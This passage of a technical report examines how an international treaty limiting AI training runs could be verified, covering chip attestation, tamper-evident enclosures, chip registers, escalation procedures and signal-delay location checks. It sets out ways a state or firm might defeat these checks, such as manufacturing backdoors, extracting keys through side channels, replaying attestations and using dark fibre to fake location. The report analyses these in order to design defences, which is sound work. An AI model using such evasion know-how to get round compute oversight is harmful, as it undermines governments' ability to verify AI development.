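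The auditors' position changes too. NPR describes evaluators of AI companies as facing a lopsided balance of power and possible conflicts of interest. To address this, AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay them. Inspectors from a rival state would not depend on the prover in this way, but the prover would worry that they were spying and would probably not grant them the full organisational access that AAL-4 assumes. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 teams to need government involvement, and perhaps security clearances and members from several jurisdictions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a way to evaluate a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

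Verifying a treaty on training runs would also be narrower than auditing a company, because the verifier mainly needs to know what the chips did. A company audit covers how well a firm manages risk, including how its models behave, and researchers told NPR that test results often reveal little about behaviour outside the test. A treaty verifier could drop most of the model testing and rely on compute accounting.

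A state also contains many operators. A thorough check of one data centre provides no evidence about the next, so a treaty would have to set levels site by site and separately test whether the list of sites was complete. Setting levels by site adapts the scheme of Brundage and colleagues, who assess whole companies.

### Tiers by adversary

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) bases tiers on who is cheating instead of how closely the auditor looks. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting duties would mostly attack software. They might alter a chip's firmware or rearrange a job so it no longer resembles training. Signed firmware and secure boot can stop much of this, and chips such as the H100 already have some form of both.

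Well-resourced non-state groups could also attack the hardware with tools that anyone can buy. They could infer a secret key from small changes in a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage as it checks a licence. States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A state could do more damage by planting a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, because every chip in the production run would contain it.

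Against firms and non-state groups, Ansari requires hardware protection that makes cheating cost more than compliance. Against states, the hardware only has to be tamper-evident. Neither requirement calls for unbreakable hardware, but the second makes physical inspection necessary, because signs of tampering deter nobody if no one checks for them.

The argument about cost also depends on the treaty's threshold. In the running example, a state would have to alter about 100,000 chips for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which supports Ansari's case. For a run of 10²⁴, it would have to alter only 1,000, and a determined government might consider that affordable.

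Destructive tests work better against a backdoor than against alterations to individual chips. If laboratories dismantled 100 chips chosen at random from the million, they would have only about a 10% chance of picking any of 1,000 altered chips. A backdoor would be in every chip they took from the affected production run, behind an unbroken seal, but it would be hard to recognise. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem.

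### Six layers that can fail separately

Baker and colleagues propose parallel layers without ranking them as tiers. Each layer is a set of methods that could, if fully developed, verify the whole agreement on its own, so it must cover every way of cheating, including the use of hidden clusters.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Records that the chips sign | The verifier may distrust the chip's makers, and hardware flaws are hard to repair |
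| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | A few loyal accomplices may suffice for a violation |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
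| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The three technical layers still need substantial research, but governments could start the three human layers with little preparation. Many people work on a large model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, though automation may shrink such teams.

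Checking with several layers gives more confidence than repeating checks with one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the prover has found a way to defeat a layer completely, and that otherwise each check has a 50% chance of catching the violation. Both figures are invented for illustration. Ten checks with that layer would miss the violation about 20% of the time, almost always because the prover had defeated the layer, so further checks would hardly help. Suppose instead that the verifier makes five checks with each of two such layers, and defeating one does not make the other easier to defeat. Each layer would miss the violation 22.5% of the time, but both would miss it only about 5% of the time.

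That gain disappears if the same trick defeats both layers. For example, if a verifier re-runs the prover's jobs on chips of the same model, a backdoor could corrupt both the original result and the check. A small team of loyal, closely watched people might also keep a secret from all three human layers. Because of these overlaps, the six layers, which Baker and colleagues call "largely independent", provide less protection than six fully independent ones would.

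Layers can also strengthen one another, because an attempt to defeat the technical layers can produce evidence for the human ones. A state that wanted to plant a backdoor would need chip designers to help, and many people at the manufacturer would normally know of a change to the design. Any of them could become a whistleblower or an intelligence source.

### Compute allocation disclosures as a lower tier

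A treaty could start with something simpler than hardware checks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an essay for the AI Futures Project, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute, for example between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors, ideally with government support, would verify that the compute they can see is divided as reported and that the company has no other compute.

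Lifland wants companies to delay more capable AI, and regards these disclosures as the first step. He argues, with medium confidence, that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips depends on them, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. This applies even to rules that do not mention compute. For instance, to verify that a company is waiting before it uses a new model internally, auditors must know that the model is not running on any of the company's chips.

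The disclosures would fit roughly at AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues, since auditors at that level already receive compute allocation records. Ruling out hidden compute is more demanding and belongs to AAL-3. This placement is an inference from what each proposal requires.

In the running example, each state would collect such reports from its operators and pass coarse national figures to the joint secretariat. If states rounded the figures to the nearest percentage point, a shift of 100,000 chips from customer service to training would change them by ten points. A shift of 1,000 chips would be a tenth of a point, which rounding could hide. The categories would also need adjusting, because "AI research" combines large training runs with small experiments that the treaty allows without notice. Even coarse figures would put a state on record about how it uses its chips before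 the secretariat chose which ones to check.

### When a check goes wrong

Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors' access depends on the stakes and on how much assurance people want. Certificates lapse when circumstances change, and serious incidents trigger a review, but the scheme has no procedure for a single chip that gives a bad answer. Such a fault makes the verifier less confident in its earlier finding, and it has to look more closely to restore that confidence.

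Baker and colleagues come closest to describing an escalation ladder, with five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site more intensively, or use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. It can then demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters, and finally the other parties can impose partial penalties. Baker and colleagues do not link these responses to particular technical faults.

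This sequence of tiers is a synthesis that no published proposal sets out. It assumes that the joint secretariat in Daley's example treaty spot-checks declared chips. After a fault, the secretariat would send a second request within an hour, obtain measurements from outside the chip within a day, and have inspectors on site within three days. These deadlines are assumptions, but the whole process has to take less time than the violation. Inspectors who arrived after two weeks could find that a twelve-day run on 1,000 chips had already finished. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could reach a site about 25 hours after the first notice.

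For the outside measurement, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that supply power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging and cameras to expose interference. Inspectors would read the meters on site, because sending the data remotely could create security problems. On-site readings would be too slow here unless inspectors lived nearby. As an alternative, Brundage and colleagues describe a data diode, a one-way link that could send out a small amount of information agreed in advance.

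#### A missed reply

A missed reply is the weakest of the four warning signs. The chip may have failed, the site may have lost its network connection, or technicians may have removed the server for repair before anyone updated the register. The secretariat would query the chip again, along with its neighbours. If only one chip fails to reply, a broken part is likely. If a whole row fails to reply, that suggests a power or network fault, but the result would look the same if the state had disconnected the row to run an undeclared job.

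When a server stops reporting, power readings can narrow down what it is doing. It cannot be training a model if it draws no power. A server at full load is working, though it may be doing so lawfully with a broken connection. If the host could not restore contact or explain the load by the next day, inspectors would go to the rack, match serial numbers to the register, and look for cables or generators that bypassed the meter.

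#### An invalid signature

An invalid signature means that the secretariat has received a reply but cannot tie it to the registered chip. A repair crew may have replaced a part without registering the new key, or a firmware update may have failed. The secretariat's own software may also have a bug, so it should test that software on a chip known to be sound when it sends the second request. It should also query other chips with the same firmware. If they all fail, the update is probably the cause.

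Meters help less in this case because they measure a chip's activity and cannot establish its identity, so a persistent fault should lead to an inspection sooner. Inspectors could check the repair log and the seals, then send the chip to a laboratory. They would probably find poor maintenance or clumsy fraud more often than sophisticated fraud, because a state that had copied the chip's key could produce valid signatures, and a state without the key would do better to blame a broken connection.

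#### A mismatch with the declaration

In a mismatch, the signature is valid but the evidence conflicts with what the state declared. A chip might report firmware that is missing from the approved list, perhaps because an update reached the chips before it reached the register. A cluster might also appear to have done more work than its declared jobs explain, which can result from the verifier's assumptions.

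To estimate how much work a cluster could have done, the verifier must assume a level of efficiency. Baker and colleagues note that training commonly achieves around half of a chip's theoretical peak. A verifier who assumed the full peak would therefore conclude that about half the work was missing from an honest declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it, although that help would pass technical knowledge to a rival.

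In the second request, the secretariat would ask for an explanation, supporting records and fresh reports from the whole cluster. It would keep the original declaration so the state could not later revise its account to fit the evidence. Power readings matter most here because they come from a device the suspect chips do not control. If the meters also contradicted the declaration, the secretariat could have part of the declared work re-run and send inspectors with a specific question.

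#### A refusal

Even a deliberate refusal can have an innocent reason. The cluster may be doing intelligence work, the request may go beyond what the treaty allows, or a company may be defying its own government. The second request would therefore go to the government and offer narrower terms, such as fewer questions or a visit under managed access. Existing meters would keep recording, and the other state could still use its satellites and intelligence services without permission.

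If the government still refused, the verifier could ask it to switch off the cluster until inspectors arrived. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues use in a cost estimate, a week's pause would cost about $336,000 for 1,000 chips and $336 million for all one million declared chips. An innocent state might accept the smaller loss to end a dispute, but it would be very unlikely to accept the larger one.

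Brundage and colleagues would let company auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a firm refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for disagreements. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make non-cooperation itself a violation. The verifier could then act on the refusal without proving that a secret training run took place.

### Who may escalate, and how faults add up

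Baker and colleagues do not specify which organisations should carry out the checks. The history of arms control suggests keeping routine steps separate from accusations. In the running example, a fault could automatically trigger the second request and the meter reading. Either state could then order an inspection from an annual quota without the other's consent, so that the suspected state could not block it.

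A pause or a penalty would need a higher bar, since a state might demand one just to slow its rival. Baker and colleagues favour requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also cite arms control research on the value of permanent consultative commissions for settling ambiguities promptly. A commission with only two members could deadlock, and the dissatisfied state would then have to resort to measures such as sanctions or suspending its own compliance.

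The commission would also have to decide whether to blame a company or its government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations, reasoning that a host government can usually detect a violation on its territory before a foreign verifier does. Suspicion would fall mainly on the company if its government reported the violation, while a failure to report could indicate the government's complicity.

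Repeated faults need to be counted together, because a patient cheater could otherwise hide a violation among ordinary breakdowns. If the secretariat tolerated silence from 1% of chips at any time, 10,000 chips could be silent in the running example. If the state managed to connect them, they could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours at peak speed.

The secretariat could instead count unexplained chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours nobody can account for. At the H100's peak rate, 10²⁴ operations take about 281,000 chip-hours, little more than 1% of what a million chips provide in one day. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes 281 million chip-hours, or almost twelve days of the entire stock. If the treaty required an inspection when unexplained chip-hours reached half the threshold amount, the margin that Baker and colleagues suggest for individual checks, there would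 be very little room for honest breakdowns with a threshold of 10²⁴ but plenty with one of 10²⁷.

The tally of unexplained hours should not return to zero when an unresponsive chip starts responding again, or a state could alternate between secret work and compliance. The secretariat would subtract hours only after confirming an innocent cause. Chips that stayed out of service for a long time could go into sealed storage, where they would stop adding to the tally. A site with many unexplained hours would receive more frequent requests until its record improved, which would give its operator a reason to keep the equipment and the register in order. If a state kept accumulating doubtful cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a partial penalty, or a full penalty with some probability, so that the state could not commit a serious violation through many ambiguous ones.

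## How a chip answers a request for a fresh attestation

The verifier names a chip and sends it a random number (a nonce). The chip returns an attestation, which the verifier checks against a list of approved values. Missed replies, invalid signatures and mismatches are failures at different steps of this exchange. The technology comes from cloud computing, where customers want proof that a rented machine is in a safe state before they send it confidential data. NVIDIA released the first commercial version for GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator it sells) with Hopper, the H100's generation.

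NVIDIA publishes only part of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) pieced together much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by instrumenting the open parts of the driver, intercepting its traffic with the chip and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Some details are still unclear. For example, NVIDIA said in a conference talk that one of the chip's internal processors handles attestation, but the patents describe a different one doing this.

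### Keys, measurements and certificates

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key, called the device identity key, into fuses on each H100, and nobody can change it afterwards.

The H100 signs its reports with a separate attestation key. At start-up, it derives this key from a fused secret and measurements of its early firmware, then signs the public half with its identity key. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or a group of settings that changes if even one bit of the original changes. A chip that started with different early firmware would therefore derive a different attestation key.

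The verifier also needs to know that the identity key belongs to a real NVIDIA chip. It relies on five certificates, each a signed statement about who holds a key.

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key, with a signature from the chip's identity key | The chip |
| Device identity | The chip's identity key, with a signature from NVIDIA's provisioning authority | The chip |
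| Provisioner | The provisioning authority | The driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's authority for that model of chip | The driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's top authority, which signs its own certificate | The verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it because a compromised driver could invent a root and build a false chain beneath it.

### One exchange, step by step

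In the commercial case that Gu and colleagues studied, the verifying software runs on the same machine as the GPU. Under a treaty like the one in Daley's example, the joint secretariat would send its request from outside that machine. Let *id* be the chip's entry in the treaty register, *N* the nonce, *m*₁ to *m*₆₄ the measurement records in an H100 report, *v* the driver and firmware versions, and *a* the private attestation key.

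1. The secretariat generates a random *N* and sends (*id*, *N*) to the host.
2. The chip assembles the report *R* = (*N*, *m*₁, …, *m*₆₄, *v*).
3. The chip computes the signature *s* = Sign(*a*, *R*).
4. The host sends back *R*, *s* and the certificates.
5. The secretariat accepts the reply only if all of these checks succeed:
   - each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it, up to the secretariat's own copy of the root;
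   - the issuer has not revoked any of the certificates;
   - the device identity certificate is the one registered under *id*;
   - *s* is a valid signature on *R* under the public attestation key;
   - the nonce in *R* is the *N* that the secretariat sent;
   - each measurement matches an approved value for version *v*.

The comparison with the register is added for treaty use. A cloud customer only needs a genuine GPU in a sound state, but the secretariat has asked about a particular one. Without this comparison, a state could use a few compliant chips to answer every request. The comparison would require inspectors to record the identity certificate of every declared chip during the baseline inspection.

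To find the approved values, NVIDIA's verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads a signed file of expected hashes for those versions, and checks that file's certificates too. A match shows that the chip holds the firmware NVIDIA published under that version number, which could still be an old version with a known flaw. The treaty parties would therefore need their own list of permitted versions. If any party did not trust an American company to run the online services that supply the expected hashes and the revocation status, they would also need a substitute for those services.

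### What the nonce adds

Without a nonce, a host could record a good reply on Monday, load forbidden firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's reply whenever the secretariat asked. The signature would still be valid. With a nonce of 256 random bits, even a host that had stored a trillion old replies would have only about a one in 10⁶⁵ chance of holding the right one. The chip must therefore have signed the reply after the secretariat sent the request.

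Some of the measurements the chip signs date from start-up, and they would stay the same if an attacker later took over the running software. The nonce also provides no evidence of what the chip ran between requests. An operator who knew the schedule could load approved firmware before each check and remove it afterwards, so spot-checks must be unpredictable. The deadline for a response must also be too short for the operator to restore the approved state after the request arrives.

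### A GPU report inside a CPU report

An H100 depends on the server's main processor, the CPU, to send it programs and data. In confidential mode, the GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it. Intel calls this technology TDX, and AMD has an equivalent. The CPU can sign a report, which Intel calls a quote, on the virtual machine. If the CPU and GPU reports arrived separately, a dishonest owner could combine good reports from two different servers.

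Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe a way to join them. The company Manifold Labs rents out computers that belong to anonymous strangers, so it has to assume that any of the owners might be dishonest. In each round of checks, the following happens:

1. A checking computer sends the virtual machine a nonce *N*.
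2. Software in the virtual machine obtains a signed report *G* on all the attached GPUs and collects a description *d* of the machine.
3. The software places *G* and *d* in the quote's user data field, which is free space for whatever the virtual machine wants to include.
4. The CPU signs the whole quote, *Q* = Sign(*c*, (*N*, *b*, *G*, *d*)), where *c* is the CPU's attestation key and *b* is a hash of the software that the virtual machine loaded at start-up.

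An Intel service checks the signature on *Q*. Manifold's server then compares *b* with the value it calculated when it built the virtual machine, and checks *G*. The computer receives paid work only if all three checks pass.

The link between the two reports depends on the software in the virtual machine. The CPU signs whatever that software puts in the user data field and does not examine the GPUs. *b* identifies the software that started, so a verifier who has studied its code can be fairly confident that it requested the GPU report from the GPUs in the same server. A treaty verifier should also require *N* to appear inside *G*. Otherwise, compromised software could put an old GPU report in a fresh quote.

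Manifold repeats the check roughly every 72 minutes. It also encrypts the virtual machine's disk and releases the key only after the machine passes a check at start-up, so the disk stays unreadable if the owner alters the start-up software. Manifold can be this strict because the owners want its business. A state that failed a check would lose nothing comparable unless the treaty imposed a penalty.

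At the first successful check, Manifold's server records the computer's internet address and then rejects requests from any other address. This makes it harder to copy the virtual machine to another site, but the address doesn't prove where the computer is, because the owner can forward traffic. Measuring signal delay gives a verifier better evidence of where a chip is.

### How long a reply takes

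*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) timed attestation on a server with Intel CPUs and one NVIDIA H200, a GPU closely related to the H100. Collecting evidence from the CPU and GPU, sending it to the verifier, checking it and returning the result took 1.1611 seconds on average over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.0313 seconds.

EnclaveX can also attest the program running inside the virtual machine, because an administrator with access to the machine could otherwise interfere with that program or its data. In a separate set of 100 runs, this step added an average of 0.0147 seconds, or about 1.3%. The standard deviation for this step was 0.1508 seconds, about ten times the average, so the average is only a rough estimate.

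The experiment left out several delays and checks that treaty verification would involve. The verifier ran on the same server, so no data crossed a long-distance network, and a local cache already held Intel's certificates. Intel's library could not verify quotes from the researchers' pre-production system, so they skipped that step. They also skipped the GPU measurements that their verification software did not recognise. The test program did nothing except exit. The result is good evidence that an honest server can reply within seconds, but a treaty could not base an exact deadline on it.

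At 1.16 seconds per chip, querying chips one at a time would take a verifier about 19 minutes for 1,000 chips and 13 days for the million declared chips in the running example. The verifier could finish sooner by querying multiple servers at once, because chips on different servers can prepare their reports at the same time.

Keeping the chips in confidential mode could slow them far more than answering attestation requests does. Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on the H200 in confidential mode and measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63%. The overhead was smallest when the GPU handled many inference requests together, because encryption slows the traffic between CPU and GPU but not the computation itself. NVIDIA claims that its newer Blackwell chips reach up to 98% of normal inference performance in this mode, but neither figure is for a large training run.

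### Attesting many chips together

The first software releases for Hopper limited attestation to one GPU at a time. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine. Older accounts describe this as a limit of GPU attestation in general, and Ansari repeated this in April 2026.

NVIDIA has since added a mode called Protected PCIe, which places eight H100s or H200s and the four switches between them in one confidential virtual machine. The attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. Traffic between the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast internal connection, stays unencrypted for speed, so someone with access to those connections might be able to read or alter it.

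Blackwell chips have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the software to use it came later. An earlier NVIDIA release allowed only one B200, a Blackwell chip, per confidential virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200s worked together under a newer driver. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a related product now list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use.

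The next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends this protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment and says it is in full production. These claims come from the manufacturer and the trade press, and independent researchers took years to work out how the H100 behaved.

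A verifier can query 100,000 chips without group attestation by sending each one its own nonce. Unlike separate reports, a group report shows which chips share a machine and the state of the switches between them. That matters for a treaty on large training runs, which depend on connecting many chips. But a run on 100,000 chips would span 12,500 eight-GPU servers or about 1,400 of the new racks, and a report on one rack would not describe its connections to the others.

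Both states would also have accelerators from other companies. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei all design their own, and China's declared stock would probably include Chinese chips. Schambach and colleagues note that trusted execution also exists for processors from the British company Graphcore, and Gu and colleagues cite research designs for other types of AI chip. For every type of chip it covered, the treaty would need a unique key that the owner cannot copy, a trustworthy record of the firmware, and a list of approved values.

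### What a valid reply proves

If every check succeeds, the secretariat can conclude that a genuine chip with the registered identity signed the report during the exchange, and that its measured firmware and settings were on the approved list. This conclusion assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's keys, that the manufacturer certified only real chips, and that the chip's firmware takes these measurements correctly.

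The reply doesn't show where the chip is or what it has computed. A host could forward the request to a chip in another country and pass back the answer. The measurements cover firmware and settings, and a chip can use the same approved firmware to run a customer's chatbot or to do forbidden training. In the running example, all 1,000 chips working on an undeclared run of 10²⁴ operations could answer every request correctly, so the secretariat would need separate evidence about workloads to catch them. The reply also gives no information about chips that the state never registered.

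Approved firmware may also have weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 leaves some of the bookkeeping for its command traffic unencrypted, so a compromised host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They also tried to read about four million addresses through which a host can normally inspect and control the GPU. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and public documentation doesn't explain what all of those addresses do. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA.

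### When the owner is the suspect

Commercial attestation protects a customer who rents a machine and distrusts the company that runs it. According to Gu and colleagues, the security model assumes that an attacker may control the host's software, replace the GPU's firmware, intercept traffic between the GPU and the CPU, or remove the GPU from the server. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, which are difficult and could easily destroy the chip.

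A treaty verifier could not rule out physical attacks. The suspected party would own the chips and could study them in its own laboratories for years, and researchers have already published physical attacks on such hardware. A state could practise on spare chips, accept losing some and choose which chips to alter, while a thief who wants a particular customer's data has to attack the chip that holds it.

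The protection also serves a different purpose under a treaty. A cloud customer wants to hide its work from the machine's owner, but under a treaty the owner already knows what the chips are doing and the verifier does not. Encrypting the work does not help the verifier, which only needs the signed report to be true. The commercial design also does not guarantee that a host will let the GPU respond at all, so a treaty needs rules about missed replies.

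Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, conclude that trusted execution environments are probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. They think the existing technology may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For agreements between states, they would use it only as a stopgap, alongside tamper-evident packaging, extra sensors and intelligence work. Ansari thinks the gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state is still large but narrowing.

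### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

For the longer term, Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) in a report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. The design adds a small computer, called the guarantee processor, that monitors the accelerator and checks whether its work follows an agreed rule. A secure enclosure protects the processor and accelerator from interference.

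The guarantee processor could inspect the accelerator's data locally and send out only a signed statement that the rule had been met, so the owner's code and data would never leave the device. The parties could update the rule only with approval from an agreed set of stakeholders. If the statement included the secretariat's nonce, the exchange would work much as it does for an H100, except that the reply would cover the chip's work as well as its firmware.

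A small, dedicated processor is easier to audit than a whole accelerator, and its designers could publish the plans without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Auditors could then scan randomly chosen processors and compare them with the published design. Another option is to fit three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and use the majority result when they disagree. This would help if one manufacturer had planted a backdoor, but less if all three processors shared a flawed design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design might deliberately introduce subtle weaknesses.

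#### Watching the data path

A guarantee processor that only reads an accelerator's own reports could receive false ones. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor could observe this traffic without relying on the accelerator's internal workings. This design would suit a treaty covering chips from several manufacturers, including chips with no suitable attestation of their own.

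The best place for the interlock is uncertain. A component close to the chip can observe more but has to keep up with more data. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink and 128 through its connection to the rest of the server and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these three streams would take computing power equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's capacity, respectively. Ansari considers it an open engineering question how much passing everything through a guarantee processor would reduce performance.

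The network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster is one practical candidate. Owners can replace it without redesigning the accelerator, and it handles the traffic between servers that a large training run needs. It might also be able to read the accelerator's memory directly, although NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing so.

If every server had such a card, the cards could also control which chips work together. Before a job started, the operator would declare which devices needed to communicate. Each guarantee processor would request approval from an outside authority, then share its encryption key only with the approved devices. The authority would have a record of the cluster's layout before the job began, which a single chip's attestation cannot provide.

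#### How strong the enclosure has to be

Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, consider tamper-evident protection sufficient for checking compliance. They assume that a state under verification wants to cheat without being noticed, since a state willing to break the treaty openly could stop answering requests. Seals and data centres' existing cameras may be enough to make tampering with many devices risky. If the treaty also relied on the hardware to prevent forbidden work, the enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator if it detected tampering. That would require sensors, a battery, a reliable way to make the chip unusable, and confidence that false alarms would be rare.

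An intermediate design would derive the device's secret key from physical properties of its enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a fine mesh in the walls. Opening the enclosure would change those properties and destroy the key. The device would then fail the next request for an attestation, revealing the damage even if no inspector had visited the site.

Sealing an accelerator makes it harder to cool and repair. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure. Faults are also common in large clusters. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Enclosing each accelerator separately would limit the loss when a part failed. An enclosure around many accelerators would be quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside,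 and an attacker who broke into it would gain access to many accelerators at once.

Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though nobody outside government knows what this would cost per device. That cost matters more than whether a single attack is possible, because a state would have to open many enclosures without leaving traces that a random inspection would find.

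The hardware would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEG into all leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the change would be complete between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding components to existing servers would be faster, but an owner might more easily disconnect them from the accelerators they monitor.

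## Locating declared chips and finding undeclared ones

Before the secretariat in the running example sends its first request, it needs a register of every declared chip and a way to confirm that each chip is at its registered location. Finding chips that a state has kept off the register requires different methods.

### A register from factory to scrapyard

Scher and Thiergart propose that data centre operators register every AI chip they own and its location, and update the entry whenever the chip changes hands. They think governments could set this up in less than a year, because it needs no new hardware. Registering the millions of existing chips is the hard part, because nobody has tracked them centrally.

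In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne point to mobile phones as a precedent for a chip register. Every phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. But a stolen phone is of little use without a network, whereas a cluster of chips can train a model with no outside connection, so a chip register depends much more on people checking it.

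An entry would hold the chip's serial number, owner and location, along with its identity certificate if the treaty uses attestation. New chips are the easy case, since fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data centre. After that, the operator would report every move, sale, repair and failure, so that at any time:

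chips expected at a site = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures − confirmed destructions

The last term needs the most care. Suppose that 1% of the million declared chips fail each year. If the secretariat accepted operators' reports without checking them, 10,000 chips a year would leave the register, ten times as many as a state needs to complete 10²⁴ operations in twelve days. A chip reported as failed should therefore stay on the register until an inspector has seen it destroyed or sealed it in storage.

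Inspectors then compare the register with the chips in the racks. At a minute per chip and eight hours a day, 100 inspectors could count a million chips in about three weeks, not including travel. They should read each identity from the chip itself, not a label, or the host could show them the same chips at two sites. For later visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of the chips expected at each site. They would add security cameras and joint monitoring of everything that passes through the exits if inspections are too rare to catch chips that leave and return between visits. They would also move chips into fewer buildings, though companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

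A missing 1,000 chips would stand out only if honest errors affected fewer than 0.1% of the entries.

### What a signal's delay can prove

Between visits, the secretariat could check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be near. If a reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip is no further away than

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond puts the responder within 150 kilometres. In optical fibre, signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives 100 kilometres. The verifier cannot safely subtract the time the chip spent preparing its answer, because the owner could exaggerate it. Each extra millisecond of processing therefore widens the circle by another 100 to 150 kilometres.

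This rules out timing a full attestation. The one that Schambach and colleagues measured took 1.16 seconds, long enough for light to travel 174,000 kilometres and back, so timing it would not exclude any location on Earth. The timed exchange has to be much shorter. For example, the chip could sign only the nonce and send the evidence about its firmware afterwards.

A verifier can measure how quickly a chip responds to several landmarks, which are servers at known positions. Each response time limits how far the chip can be from that landmark, so the chip must be where the resulting circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested this on rented accelerators, assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. In one test with 30 public landmarks, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the method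 could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia. Using 169 measuring devices from RIPE Atlas, a public network, gave a far better result for a B200. The nearest device received a response in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the chip within 79 kilometres, and the overlap excluded all eleven false locations tested. For an older chip with no reliable device so close, the smallest circle had a radius of 298 kilometres.

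The assumed signal speed matters when a state is the suspect. An undated design document that builds on Brass and Aarne's work, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, has the landmarks ping each other first to measure how delay relates to distance on ordinary routes. It cites research with a median error under 100 kilometres. But a state could lease dark fibre, unused cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Replies would then arrive sooner than the measurements predict, making the chip seem closer than it was. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre doesn't set a strict limit either, since a radio link through the air is faster. Only the full speed of light gives a bound that no owner can beat, and at that speed the B200's circle grows from 79 to 118 kilometres.

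An owner can always add delay, so a slow reply does not show that a chip is far away. The test can confirm that a chip is near its declared site but can't prove that it is absent from a forbidden one. This is tolerable for a treaty, because the state would have to show where its chips are, and the secretariat could treat a slow reply like a missed one. The secretariat would, however, need landmarks inside both countries. According to the design document, China's internet filtering and network layout may lengthen delays or produce odd routes. This would matter a great deal for a treaty that included China, though it hardly affects export controls, which only need to confirm that chips are still in permitted countries.

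### From a proposal to a condition of sale

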